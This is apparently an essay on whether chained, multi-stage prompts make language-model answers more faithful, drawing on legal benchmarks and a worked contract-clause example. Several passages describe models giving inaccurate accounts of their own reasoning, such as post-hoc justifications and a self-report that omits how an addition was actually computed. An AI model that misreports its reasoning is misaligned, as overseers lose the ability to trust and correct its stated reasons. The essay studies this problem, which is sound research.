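# Do intermediate steps in multi-stage prompting make model outputs more faithful?

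## Chained prompts and the meanings of "faithful"

Multi-stage prompting splits one task across several calls to a language model, with the output of each call becoming part of the input to the next. For example, a system for reading contracts might use one call to analyse a clause, another to list the obligations in it, and a third to give a verdict. The analysis and the list are intermediate results. People build systems this way partly to get better answers and partly because they can read the intermediate results, which look like the reasons for the answer. But even when those reasons look good, the answer may not have come from them.

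On present evidence, intermediate steps often make answers more accurate, but the answers depend on the steps less than a reader would assume. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write a checklist, a query or a similar structure before answering, then edited the structure to imply a different answer. On a benchmark of statements about tables, writing a query first raised average accuracy from 41% to 49%, but the answers agreed with the query both before and after the edit in only about 22% of cases. Some of the disagreement may arise because models struggle to work out what a query returns.

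Legal tests support the same conclusion. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, found that models told to name the governing legal authority named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of outputs. But on a set of non-disclosure agreements, swapping the contractual obligation in question for an unrelated one changed the verdict in only 43.3% to 50.0% of cases. Part of that gap doesn't indicate unfaithfulness, since two different obligations can lead to the same verdict.

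How a system divides the work also matters. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model answer sub-questions in separate calls. Its final answers responded more to changes in the reasoning than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.8%.

### From one call to several

A prompt is the text that a language model receives. A call is one run of the model, in which it continues the prompt with new text. Nothing carries over from one call to another unless the surrounding software puts it into the next prompt. So a search for what could have influenced an answer can start with the prompt for that call. Any other influence comes from the model's training.

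Chain-of-thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, usually within a single call. A user can ask for it, but Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) that it also emerges from training that rewards it.

Prompt chaining spreads the steps over separate calls. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) introduced the idea with the example of turning blunt feedback on a presentation into a friendly and useful paragraph. A single call produced a vague paragraph. The chain used one call to split the feedback into separate problems, another to suggest fixes for each problem, and a last one to write the paragraph. In a study with 20 participants, people got better results with chains about 82% of the time. They also found the system more transparent, since they could read and edit the text between the steps. Much of the appeal of multi-stage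 pipelines is still the hope that readable steps make a system more transparent.

A chain can be as short as two calls. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, built one under the name zero-shot chain-of-thought ("zero-shot" because the prompt contains no worked examples). It works like this:

1. The reasoning prompt consists of the question followed by "Let's think step by step." The model writes out its reasoning.
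2. The answer prompt consists of the whole reasoning prompt, the reasoning the model just wrote, and a closing phrase such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". The model completes the phrase.

With a GPT-3 model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic benchmark MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the school-maths benchmark GSM8K. The method didn't help on common-sense questions, and accuracy on one such benchmark fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. A jump of 61 points is hard to explain unless many of the answers depended somehow on the reasoning text, but we can't tell from it whether a particular answer did, or which sentences mattered. The answer prompt also repeats the original question, so the model could in principle answer from the question and ignore the reasoning.

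### A contract clause in three calls

Change-of-control clauses in contracts offer a more realistic case. They set out what happens to the parties' rights when one of them gets new owners or new management. *Answering Questions in Stages* (Roegiest and Chitta, 2024) tests prompt chaining on these clauses because they are long and full of material irrelevant to the question. The consequences also look alike. A party may have to notify the other side or wait for its consent, or the other side may gain a right to terminate.

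Suppose a supply contract contains this clause:

> The Supplier shall notify the Customer in writing within 30 days after any Change of Control. The Customer may then terminate this Agreement on 60 days' notice. Neither party may assign this Agreement without the other's prior written consent. A Change of Control is not an assignment.

The question is whether the supplier needs the customer's consent before a change of control. It does not. The customer can end the contract afterwards but cannot block the deal. The word "consent" appears in a sentence about assignment (transferring the contract to someone else), so a careless reader could wrongly conclude that a change of control requires it too. A three-call pipeline might handle the clause as follows.

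| Call | Text that goes in | Text that comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Instruction, question, full clause | "The clause deals with a change of control and with assignment. The question concerns a change of control." |
| Extraction | Instruction, analysis, full clause | "Supplier: give written notice within 30 days after a change of control. Customer: may terminate on 60 days' notice." |
| Final judgement | Instruction, question, list of obligations and, in some designs, the full clause | "No. The supplier must give notice but does not need consent." |

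The last row covers two designs. The final call may receive the full clause, which can then affect the answer without going through the list, or it may receive only the list, which makes the pipeline a bottleneck design. Roegiest and Chitta used a bottleneck with two calls. The first summarised the clause given the question, and the second chose among fixed answer options using the summary instead of the clause.

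### Four ways to be right

A reader who calls the output of this pipeline "good" or "faithful" could mean at least four things.

Accuracy depends only on the final answer, which in this example should be "no". Source fidelity is agreement between an intermediate result and the document behind it, in this case between the list of obligations and the clause. Many papers on summarisation call this "faithfulness" too, which causes confusion.

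The two can part ways, as they did in one of Roegiest and Chitta's real examples, from an agreement between the chip company AMD and a manufacturer, FoundryCo. The clause barred AMD from using a certain second manufacturer after a change of control. The summary restated the definition and the restriction properly. The answering call then picked the correct option, that some obligation other than notice or consent applied, and added a wrong one, that the agreement remains in effect regardless. The clause does not explicitly state that. (The company's own people debated this kind of answer before settling on the correct one, so the model had some excuse.)

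Plausibility and faithfulness both concern the stated reasons. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". In the contract example, the sentence "the supplier must give notice but does not need consent" is plausible if a lawyer finds it convincing, and faithful if the model answered "no" because notice is required and consent is not.

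Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. Checking against correct answers doesn't help either, since wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones. By that standard, the participants in the *AI Chains* study could report that the steps were readable and useful to edit, but not whether they were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified, however open its design looks. This applies to chains, even though their steps are visible. In their view, faithfulness comes in degrees, and the practical problem is to find out when an explanation is faithful enough to use.

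A plausible explanation can be wrong, and even a reader who has the correct answer may not notice. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a panel of language models some computer code, another model's security analysis of it, and the reference answer. Three models produced 34 incorrect analyses, and the panel marked only 4 of them as incorrect. In one case, it unanimously accepted a neat explanation of how certain characters would overflow a block of memory, which human reviewers rejected as technically wrong.

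Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into more testable parts:

- Causal relevance: each step matters to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its negation and get the same answer, the step is idle.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion really comes from the reasoning, and not from some other factor with the reasoning attached afterwards.
- Completeness: the reasoning discloses every critical cause of the answer, though it need not describe every internal computation.
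- Soundness: the reasoning follows the proper standards of logic or law.

Barez and colleagues write that soundness, one of their four criteria, is not a strict requirement for faithfulness, because a model can itself reason badly. A few lines later, they call the four criteria jointly necessary. It is better not to require soundness. If faithful reasons had to be sound, there could be no faithful explanation of a model's mistakes, which are what people most want explained.

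### Right for the wrong reasons, and the reverse

Barez and colleagues describe a real case in which a model's explanation didn't fully match how it reached its answer. Researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. Alongside features that performed addition, they found something more like a lookup table, with a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. But when they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method would give the model's correct answer, but the description leaves out a good part of what the model did. The model gave this explanation on request after answering, so it is a self-report and not a chain-of-thought, but a chain-of-thought can be unfaithful in the same way.

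In the contract example, suppose the final prompt includes the remark "We're fairly sure no consent is needed." The final call returns "no" and cites the notice duty. When someone deletes only the remark, the answer changes to "yes". The original answer was accurate, its reason was plausible, and the extracted list matched the clause, but the reason was a post-hoc justification for an answer that the remark had determined.

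Now take the opposite failure. The extraction call muddles the sentence about assignment and writes, "Supplier: obtain the customer's prior written consent to a change of control." The final call receives only that list and returns "yes, because the supplier must obtain the customer's consent". That is wrong. But if correcting the line turns the answer to "no", the stated reason was the operative one, and the explanation of the final judgement is faithful. A lawyer who reads the list beside the clause can find the error and repair it. (The list does not explain why the extraction call misread the clause. Faithfulness at the last step leaves earlier steps as opaque as before.)

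A wrong answer with faithful reasons may well be better for someone supervising such a system, because the error is visible in the stated reasoning. In the case of the planted remark, every check of the visible text finds nothing wrong, and the next remark may lead the model to a wrong answer.

### Why lawyers care

This worry matters in law because a legal decision has to come with reasons. According to an English High Court judgment quoted by Hill (2026) in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, reasons let the losing party know why it lost and consider whether to appeal. If that party appeals, the appeal court reviews those reasons.

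A supplier might lose a dispute because a pipeline found that it needed consent. Its lawyer points out that the consent sentence covers assignment only. This objection undermines the verdict only if the stated reason produced it. Otherwise, the system can drop the bad reason, keep the verdict and generate a new reason. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge takes it for the model's reasoning.

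One could reply that human judges may also decide first and write their reasons later, and that an appeal court reviews the written reasons, not the judge's psychology. Sound reasons may be enough for a single decision that a person has checked line by line. The reply is much weaker for a system that reads thousands of contracts, because people use the reasons they checked to guess how the system treats the clauses they didn't check.

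Researchers often overlook this distinction. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought, and 21.7% relied on the written reasoning as an account of a model's internal computation. In law and finance, 3 of 13 papers did so, which is too small a sample to conclude much about the field.

### The IRAC scheme

Many legal pipelines copy their stages from IRAC (Issue, Rule, Application, Conclusion), a scheme that American law students learn. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) explain it in *LegalBench*, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks, using a fictional company called BusinessMart that sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida.

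The issue is where BusinessMart has its "principal place of business", which bears on whether a federal court can hear a case against it. The rule, from the Supreme Court's decision in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, is that a corporation's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct and control its activities. Application means matching the facts to the rule, and here the chief executive and the board work in California. The conclusion is that BusinessMart's principal place of business is in California.

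The supply contract follows the same pattern. The issue is whether the supplier needs consent, and the clause provides the rule. Applying the rule requires noticing that a change of control triggers notice and a right to terminate, while assignment requires consent. In the three-call pipeline, the analysis call identifies the issue, the extraction call finds the rule, and the final call applies it and gives the answer.

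*Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) describes IRAC as increasingly common in both benchmarks and prompting methods. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate among models on legal questions, treats IRAC as the legal version of chain-of-thought. The format is attractive because a lawyer can check an answer in the order lawyers expect. But this bears only on plausibility, because a model can fill in all four headings in order after something else has determined the conclusion.

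A lawyer's ordering may not be the best one for a model. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) broke 1,389 Chinese insider-trading documents into expert-defined IRAC steps, then compared a plain prompt with one that prescribed the experts' sequence and one that told the model to devise its own. The experts' sequence gave mixed results, while the self-devised one consistently improved the quality of the reasoning. Quality was measured by agreement with the experts' steps and by a score from a language model acting as judge. Neither measures faithfulness, because a model could match every expert step and still have reached the penalty another way.

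## What a chain's design can and cannot guarantee

Which text goes into each call determines some of what a chain can do. Let X be the original input, M the intermediate result and Y the final answer. In the contract example, X is the clause with the question, M is the list of obligations, and Y is "yes" or "no". An arrow, as in X → M, means that changing X can change M. X can affect Y through M (X → M → Y) or along the direct path (X → Y).

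Researchers can measure the two routes separately. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) defines the direct effect as the change in Y when someone alters X and holds the reasoning fixed, and the indirect effect as the change that reaches Y through the reasoning, M. For the supply contract, an experimenter could swap in a clause that does require consent but leave the old list in place. If the answer changes to "yes", the clause had a direct effect. To test the indirect effect, the experimenter could keep the old clause and swap in the list that the new clause would have produced. Which effect is larger can vary. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) planted hints in questions and found that the direct effect typically dominated for metadata hints, while the indirect effect was generally larger for black-square hints.

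The layout of a prompt doesn't determine whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, because the answer can depend on anything earlier in the context. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) sort the possibilities into four graphs. In a causal chain, the answer depends on the written reasoning and not directly on the instruction. In a common-cause graph, the instruction affects the answer and the reasoning does not, which makes the reasoning a post-hoc justification. Under full connection, both affect the answer, and under isolation, neither does. One model can fit different graphs on different tasks. Randomising GPT-4's reasoning cut its accuracy on multiplication from 81.6% to 4.0%, but on addition only from 99.8% to 99.4%, presumably because it could add without the written steps.

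### Three designs

A designer can't choose which path a model prefers, but can decide which paths exist.

| Design | What the final call receives | Direct path from X to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Open | X and M | Open |
| Bottleneck | M only | Closed |
| Separate contexts | Sub-questions and their answers, usually with X | Usually open, though the calls that answer sub-questions don't see X |

In the open design, which includes the two-call "Let's think step by step" prompt, Y does not have to depend on M. As Somov and colleagues point out, a model can write an M that agrees with its answer while getting that answer directly from X, so agreement between M and Y is weak evidence that M influenced Y.

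A bottleneck withholds the original text from the final stage, so that stage cannot bypass the intermediate steps. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) describes a strict version with three stages. A Collector turns the original text into a neutral report, an Evaluator assesses the report, and a Decider picks a label after reading only the assessment. The Decider could still ignore the assessment and give the same label every time. But if it is right more often than a constant label would be, the information must have come through the assessment.

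Separate contexts can block an unwanted influence on M, but they leave the direct path open. In the version that Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested, the calls that answer the sub-questions never receive the original question, while the call that splits it up and the call that combines the answers both receive it, along with its answer options. Suppose the contract prompt includes the remark "We're fairly sure no consent is needed". A call that receives only "Which events does the consent sentence cover?" can't respond to that remark. But a sub-question such as "Can you confirm that no sentence requires consent?" would pass on the remark's suggestion, and the splitting call may well write one like that because its prompt includes the remark.

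### A verdict can shape the summary

A bottleneck guarantees that the answer came through M, but not that M came before the verdict. The extraction call receives both the clause and the question, so the model may reach "no" first and then write a list that supports it. The final call reads the list and returns "no". Editing the list changes the answer, so the final call is faithful to the list, but the list itself may be a post-hoc justification written during extraction.

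Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, described this problem in systems that select some words from a text and then classify the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the classifier saw nothing else. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed by its length. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it predicts "negative" and passes on only the word "disappointed", which the classifier also labels negative. To a reader, this looks like a harmless mistake about one word, although changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the result. The selector makes its own prediction before it selects, so the process is "predict, select, predict" rather than "select, then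 predict".

That example is invented, but Jacovi and Goldberg also checked whether real selections carried hidden signals. They trained a classifier on only the positions of the selected words. On a news task with four topics, it correctly predicted the systems' decisions 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They note that this doesn't prove the systems used the signal.

A chain of ordinary prompts is less likely to develop a hidden code than those selectors, which were trained for the task. But its early steps can still reflect a predicted answer without one. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, note that a model asked to write a rationale before answering must implicitly predict the answer, because that is what the rationale explains. They also trained a separate model to answer common-sense questions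 from rationales alone. It was right 53.5% of the time with rationales from a model trained to write only rationales, and 62.0% with rationales from a model trained to give an answer as well. Tuning a pipeline for accuracy may therefore favour summaries that already reflect a verdict.

Showing the answer options to the first call makes it easier for that call to pass an answer through its intermediate output, M. If the extraction prompt offers "consent required", "notice only" and "no obligation", the model can pick one and repeat its wording in the extracted list. A length limit on M won't prevent this, because the choice takes only a word or two.

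Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) address this objection in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. They trained models to answer from the reasoning text alone, and they concede that the first step could in principle compute the answer and store it in the text. But they argue that a model can't solve a hard problem just by reading it, so it has to use the text for working. Their training also penalises text that strays far from what the original model would write. As evidence, they show that other models, even the much older GPT-2, can use the text. The argument is persuasive for long sums, but less so for a contract clause, where a model may well reach a verdict on reading. The transfer to other models is evidence against a secret code, but a slanted list in plain English would transfer just as well.

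Such leaks can occur in many ways in legal material. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), which deals with the UK Employment Tribunal, had to check whether facts extracted by a language model gave away the outcome that people were supposed to predict. Its example is a statement of facts saying that the unfair dismissal claim "was struck out". According to *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024), judges usually finalise the legal facts when they reach judgment, so even a judge's statement of facts may not be independent of the verdict.

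Checking every line of M for accuracy won't rule out a leak. The same problem occurs in concept bottleneck models, neural networks with a middle layer that must predict concepts people can name. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) shows that a component can predict its concept and still carry other information, in the worst case the whole input. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines "task leakage" as a component carrying more information about the final label than the concept itself does. In the contract example, every obligation on the list could be correct while the selection and emphasis suggest "no" more strongly than the obligations warrant. Leakage also complicates editing tests, because someone who rewrites a line may remove a cue along with the fact.

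Jacovi and Goldberg suggest two remedies. One is a summariser with no access to the final task, though no system had one when they wrote. A prompted chain can approximate this by asking for every obligation connected with a change of control without revealing the question, but the model then has to guess what will matter. The other remedy is to decide from the full text first, then find a passage that leads to the same decision on its own. That passage is evidence for a decision already made and need not be presented as its cause.

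### The price of a bottleneck

Closing the direct path also throws information away. Let R be the right answer. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, states that if M comes from X alone, then

I(R; M) ≤ I(R; X)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The summary can't contain more information about the right answer than the clause and question do. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses this to compare the lowest error rates achievable from X and from M. Someone who has X can generate M in the same way and then apply the best possible method for answering from M, so the lowest error rate from X can't be higher than the lowest from M. The argument fails if a stage adds new information, for example by searching a legal database.

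The theorem concerns an ideal predictor, and language models aren't ideal. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computation could recover the text, but to a reader with limited computation the message is nearly useless, so decrypting it creates usable information. Similarly, a stage in a chain can't add facts that X lacks, but it can make the remaining computation easier, perhaps by removing the sentence about assignment that might mislead the final call. Tran and Kiela accept that once a model uses a long or noisy context badly enough, a good summary may serve it better than the original. *PACE* (2026) adds that the comparison assumes an equal budget of reasoning tokens (the units of text a model produces), so a chain may also do better just because it uses more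 tokens.

A calculation shows how these effects trade off in a bottleneck. Suppose the extraction call keeps the decisive fact in 95% of cases. The final call is right 92% of the time when it has the fact, and 50% of the time, as good as a coin toss, when it does not. Overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.899

or 89.9%. If a single call on the full clause gets 85%, the chain is ahead by 4.9 points, and it would stay ahead until the extraction call kept the fact in fewer than about 83% of cases. If the single call gets 92%, the chain is 2.1 points behind. Better extraction alone can't put it ahead, since perfect extraction would only bring it level. The final call would have to do better with the list than the single call does with the clause.

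Assuming that the final call is right half the time when the list is faulty may overestimate accuracy. A list that wrongly includes a consent requirement for a change of control will lead the final call to the wrong answer rather than a random one. If every faulty list did that, accuracy would be 87.4%.

Real losses can be much larger. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, tested the same pipelines under two setups. In the first, each stage received only the previous stage's output, and in the second, every stage also received the original problem. In the worst case in their main comparison, gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of a set of maths problems under the first setup, 55.5% under the second, and 79.5% in a single call. In a shorter pipeline, the loss depended heavily on one stage's instruction. When that stage listed only the quantities and the question, the same model's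 score fell by 36.5 points. Telling it to keep "every relationship stated between them" as well reduced the loss to 7.0 points. The contract equivalent of the shorter list would be one with "notice", "30 days" and "consent" on it, but no record of which event triggers which duty.

### Errors across several stages

If every stage must succeed and nothing repairs a failure, the success rates multiply. With independent failures, three stages at 95% each give 85.7%, and ten give 59.9%.

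But a model working through many steps in a single context also tends to make more mistakes as the context fills up. Splitting the job gives each part a fresh context, but every handover may lose something. Anchan and Sen (2026) weigh these two effects in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. In their invented example, a model checks a ledger one transaction at a time, and its chance of a mistake rises from about 1% at the start to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. They then measured both effects for one model on a ledger task and calculated that splitting should help beyond about 10 steps. It did help at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they tried nothing shorter, so the crossover remains untested. On this reasoning, three calls on one short clause will probably lose more at the handovers than they gain from fresh contexts.

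Multiplying the rates overstates the damage if a later stage can correct an earlier one. It can do so only if it has access to whatever the earlier stage got wrong. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, planted a wrong number in the first stage of a four-stage maths pipeline. When later stages saw only the previous output, the four models kept between 23% and 67% of the accuracy they had without the fault. When all the later stages saw the original problem again, they kept between 69% and 96%. Adding a checker helped little if it could not see the problem. Accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher with a checker that could see the problem than with one that could not, and on two models the checker that could not see it changed nothing.

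Even a checker that sees everything may miss the same errors as the writer. In Anchan and Sen's model, if a checker would catch 80% of errors when its failures are independent of the writer's, it catches only 40% when the dependence between them is 0.5.

Showing the problem again in the final call improves accuracy by restoring a direct path from the problem to the answer. In the contract calculation, suppose the final call also receives the clause and gets 85% right when the list lacks the decisive fact. If the clause doesn't distract it in the other cases, accuracy rises from 89.9% to about 91.7%. But the final call can then ignore M as well as catch mistakes in it. Bu and colleagues call their repair "the single call in disguise". In the planted-error experiment, they replaced the faulty message with an uninformative line while keeping the problem in view. They detected no difference in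 accuracy on two models, which suggests (on only 120 problems) that these models were largely solving the problem afresh. The other two did better with the uninformative line, by 12.5 and 20.8 points, so the faulty message had still been leading them to wrong answers.

### Predictions

These arguments lead to several predictions that experiments can test:

- If someone edits M and leaves X alone, answers should follow the edit more often in a bottleneck than in an open design. The difference should be largest on tasks that the model can solve from X without help.
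- A misleading suggestion in the original question should have less effect when separate calls answer the sub-questions. Some effect should remain, because the splitting and combining calls still see it.
- If a model writes M to fit a verdict, signs of the verdict should be detectable before it has finished M. Hiding the question and the answer options from the first call should weaken them.
- Chains should improve accuracy most on long or cluttered inputs and on problems that a single call handles badly. On short inputs that a single call already handles well, a bottleneck should do worse.
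- If a program carries out the last step using M alone, the direct path is closed and the program can't misread M. Any wrong answer must then come from M or from the rules in the program.

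## Benchmark comparisons of chained and single prompts

The predictions about accuracy are the easiest to check because checking them requires only an answer key. A researcher puts the same questions to a chain and to a single prompt and compares the scores. But the two versions usually differ in more than the number of calls. The chain may have longer instructions, include the answer options earlier, or generate several hundred more words before the answer, and any of these could cause the difference in scores. Some studies of "multi-step" legal reasoning list the steps inside one prompt instead of testing a chain.

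### Contract clauses in one call or two

Roegiest and Chitta compared chained and single prompts directly. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the design is still instructive. In-house lawyers reviewed about 200 contract clauses from American and Canadian company filings and marked the correct answers to four multiple-choice questions. The questions covered what a change of control requires, what a party must do to assign the agreement, which types of insurance a party must have, and which events trigger the force majeure clause (which deals with unforeseeable events such as wars and natural disasters). A question can have several correct options, and an answer is an "exact match" only if the model picks all of them and no others.

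They tried four prompts:

- P1 is a single call with the clause, the question and the options.
- P2 is also a single call, but adds definitions and warnings, for instance that notice of termination is different from notice of a change of control.
- P3 is the two-call bottleneck. The summarising call doesn't see the options, and the answering call is essentially P2 with the summary in place of the clause.
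- P4 is P3 with the definitions and the answer options added to the first call.

The exact-match scores, in percent, were as follows (GPT-4o first, GPT-4 Turbo second).

| Prompt | Calls | Change of control | Assignment | Insurance | Force majeure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 47 / 55 | 84 / 81 | 51 / 51 | 68 / 73 |
| P2 | 1 | 49 / 41 | 83 / 79 | 48 / 49 | 63 / 73 |
| P3 | 2 | 51 / 50 | 73 / 84 | 51 / 44 | 54 / 57 |
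| P4 | 2 | 57 / 66 | 83 / 80 | 58 / 54 | 68 / 73 |

P4 scores higher than P1 on change of control and insurance, a point lower on assignment, and the same on force majeure. Averaged over all eight cases, P4 scores 67% and P1 scores 64%. Even if every question used all 200 clauses, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The gains of 10 and 11 points on change of control are probably real, since they appear in both models, but the 3-point gain on insurance could easily be noise.

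But P4 differs from P1 in several ways. Comparing P2 with P3 better isolates the effect of the summary, because their final prompts are nearly the same and only P3 replaces the clause with a summary. P3 did better than P2 in four of the eight cases and worse in the other four, and its average was lower, at 58% compared with 61%. P3 also scored below the plain P1 in five of the eight cases. So replacing a clause with a summary doesn't help by itself, at least with these models.

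The force majeure question shows one way a bottleneck loses information. One of its options is that the clause contains catch-all language, such as "any other act or condition whatsoever beyond the reasonable control of a party". GPT-4o caught 98% of these cases with P1 but 67% with P3, and GPT-4 Turbo fell from 97% to 76%. Presumably the first call listed the fires, strikes and wars but dropped the boilerplate at the end because nothing in its prompt marked it as important. With P4, which shows the options to the first call, the figures recovered to 100% and 97%.

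Including the options in P4's first call may have improved accuracy by showing the model what to keep in the summary, but it may also have let the model choose an answer at that stage. Roegiest and Chitta found that P4's summaries often mentioned which options would be appropriate. In the AMD contract, the summary opened by copying out option (c) in full and then explained why the clause fitted it. They compare this summary to the explanation a model gives when someone asks why it chose an option. When a summary does this, the model has already answered the question from the full clause, and the second call does little more than copy the letter. The accuracy gain is still real, but it can't count as evidence that the model worked from a neutral summary to an answer.

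In one side experiment, the first call had to list each party's requirements, obligations and duties after a change of control, much like the extraction step in the supply contract example. GPT-4 Turbo's exact match was 16 points lower, because the model inferred many obligations that the clauses don't state. This more lawyerly intermediate result was less faithful to the source. The other side experiment kept P1's single call and added a field for an explanation. GPT-4o's exact match dropped by 15 points, even though the explanations looked much like P4's summaries.

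### Expert steps inside one prompt

In two larger Chinese legal benchmarks, the steps are instructions in a single prompt instead of separate calls. In MSLR, the insider-trading benchmark from Yu and colleagues, the plain prompt already asks for a complete chain of reasoning. The expert version also tells the model to work in order through the formation of the inside information, the person's awareness of it, the trades, the illegal gains, the applicable law and the penalty. With the expert version, 13 of 19 models matched more of the experts' annotated steps and 6 matched fewer.

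The experts' steps tended to lower the scores of models that already reason at length before answering. The judge model's score for DeepSeek-R1 fell from 94.8 to 62.7, and its score for QwQ-32B fell from 93.7 to 59.9. The score for GPT-4o, which has no such reasoning mode, rose from 68.5 to 89.0. In a case about an official who bought shares in December 2007, DeepSeek-R1 correctly applied the 2005 version of the Securities Law when given the plain prompt, but cited the 2019 version when given the experts' steps.

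Yu and colleagues think the imposed structure interferes with the way these models reason on their own. They may be right, but there is some reason to doubt the size of the drop. The judge was not blind, since it saw all the answers together, each labelled with the type of prompt that produced it. However, the judge's criteria list the same six stages as the expert prompt, which should have helped the expert version. The match with the annotated steps, which doesn't depend on the judge's opinion, also fell for DeepSeek-R1, though by much less (from 65.8% to 58.6%).

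Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LexChain*, got nearly the opposite result on 1,000 Chinese tort cases (civil claims over harms such as traffic accidents and workplace injuries). Their prompt takes the model through the parties, the type of dispute, the statutes, liability, damages and the judgment, again apparently within one call. It raised the overall scores of all eight models they tried by 3 to 15 points. DeepSeek-R1 gained the most, from 45.4 to 60.8.

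So the same model lost about a third of its score with expert steps on one benchmark and gained about a third on the other. The scoring probably explains part of the difference. In LexChain, GPT-4o graded seven items, and the step-by-step prompt follows the same list, so a model that follows the prompt is less likely to leave an item out. DeepSeek-R1's score for citing the right statutes rose from 12.5 to 44.3, while its score for naming the plaintiffs, which any answer would do, barely moved from 97.5. But its damages score also rose, from 21.3 to 37.8, and a model can't get the amount right just by mentioning it, so some of the gain looks like better analysis.

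The choice of steps matters too. Xie and colleagues trained three small models on general legal syllogisms (a rule, the facts, a conclusion), and all three got worse at tort cases. Training on steps specific to tort law helped all three. These results don't support a general claim that step-by-step prompting helps or hurts in law.

Yu, Huang and Shao's *Structured Evaluation of Legal Reasoning in LLMs* divided six Taiwanese exam questions on family and inheritance law into 68 sub-questions, which four models answered one at a time. Gemini's accuracy rose the most, from 83.2% to 94.5%. However, a person confirmed or corrected each sub-answer before the next question, so the models wrote their final essays from checked answers. The corrections very likely helped, so the gains are weak evidence of what dividing the questions achieves alone.

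### Extracting and summarising judgments

Some legal pipelines turn a judgment into a record or a summary rather than deciding anything. Their extra stages are meant to keep the output complete and faithful to the source.

*From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has processed about 330,000 Italian tax judgments. The system mostly uses a single call, but it splits the work into separate calls when the section with the court's reasoning exceeds 4,100 characters. The first call lists the legal issues in the judgment, with the outcome and a summary of each. Then, for each issue, another call receives the issue, its outcome and the whole judgment again, and fills in the facts, the citations and the judge's reasoning.

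They split the task because the model, DeepSeek V3, seemed to default to a certain output length. On long judgments with several issues, a single prompt gave records that were too brief and left issues out. They observed this while building the system and don't present it as a measured gain, and they expect that a more powerful model would manage with one prompt. If they are right, some chains exist to work around a cheap model's default output length, not to improve its reasoning.

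The chain produces the outcome first, and a later call writes the reasons with that outcome as input. This order is harmless here because the reasons are the judge's and already appear in the judgment. In a system that decides cases, the same order would make the reasons a post-hoc justification by design.

Piccioli and colleagues use a program, not the extra call, to protect source fidelity. The program searches the original judgment for every extracted citation, by its wording, by a standard identifier, or by its number and year, and removes any it can't find. They have no equally strict check for the free-text fields, where a second model would have to do the checking and might hallucinate too.

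*A Tree-of-Thoughts Inspired Hybrid Approach for Legal Case Judgement Summarization using LLMs* (Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh, 2026) uses three prompts in sequence. In the first, the model copies key sentences about the facts, issues, ruling and reasoning. In the second, it scores these extracts, and in the third, it writes a summary from the extracts alone. On 50 Indian judgments, the sequence did slightly better than single prompts on most measures. With DeepSeek-R1, for example, it scored 0.306 on adjacent word pairs shared with an expert's summary, compared with 0.295 for the better single prompt.

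I would not — that is, a careful reader should not — read much into a hundredth of a point.

The single prompts were also only two sentences long and mentioned none of the four headings, so the chained prompts' better instructions may explain the gain. The measure compares each summary with the expert's summary rather than with the judgment, so a summary that named the wrong winner could still share most of its word pairs with the expert's.

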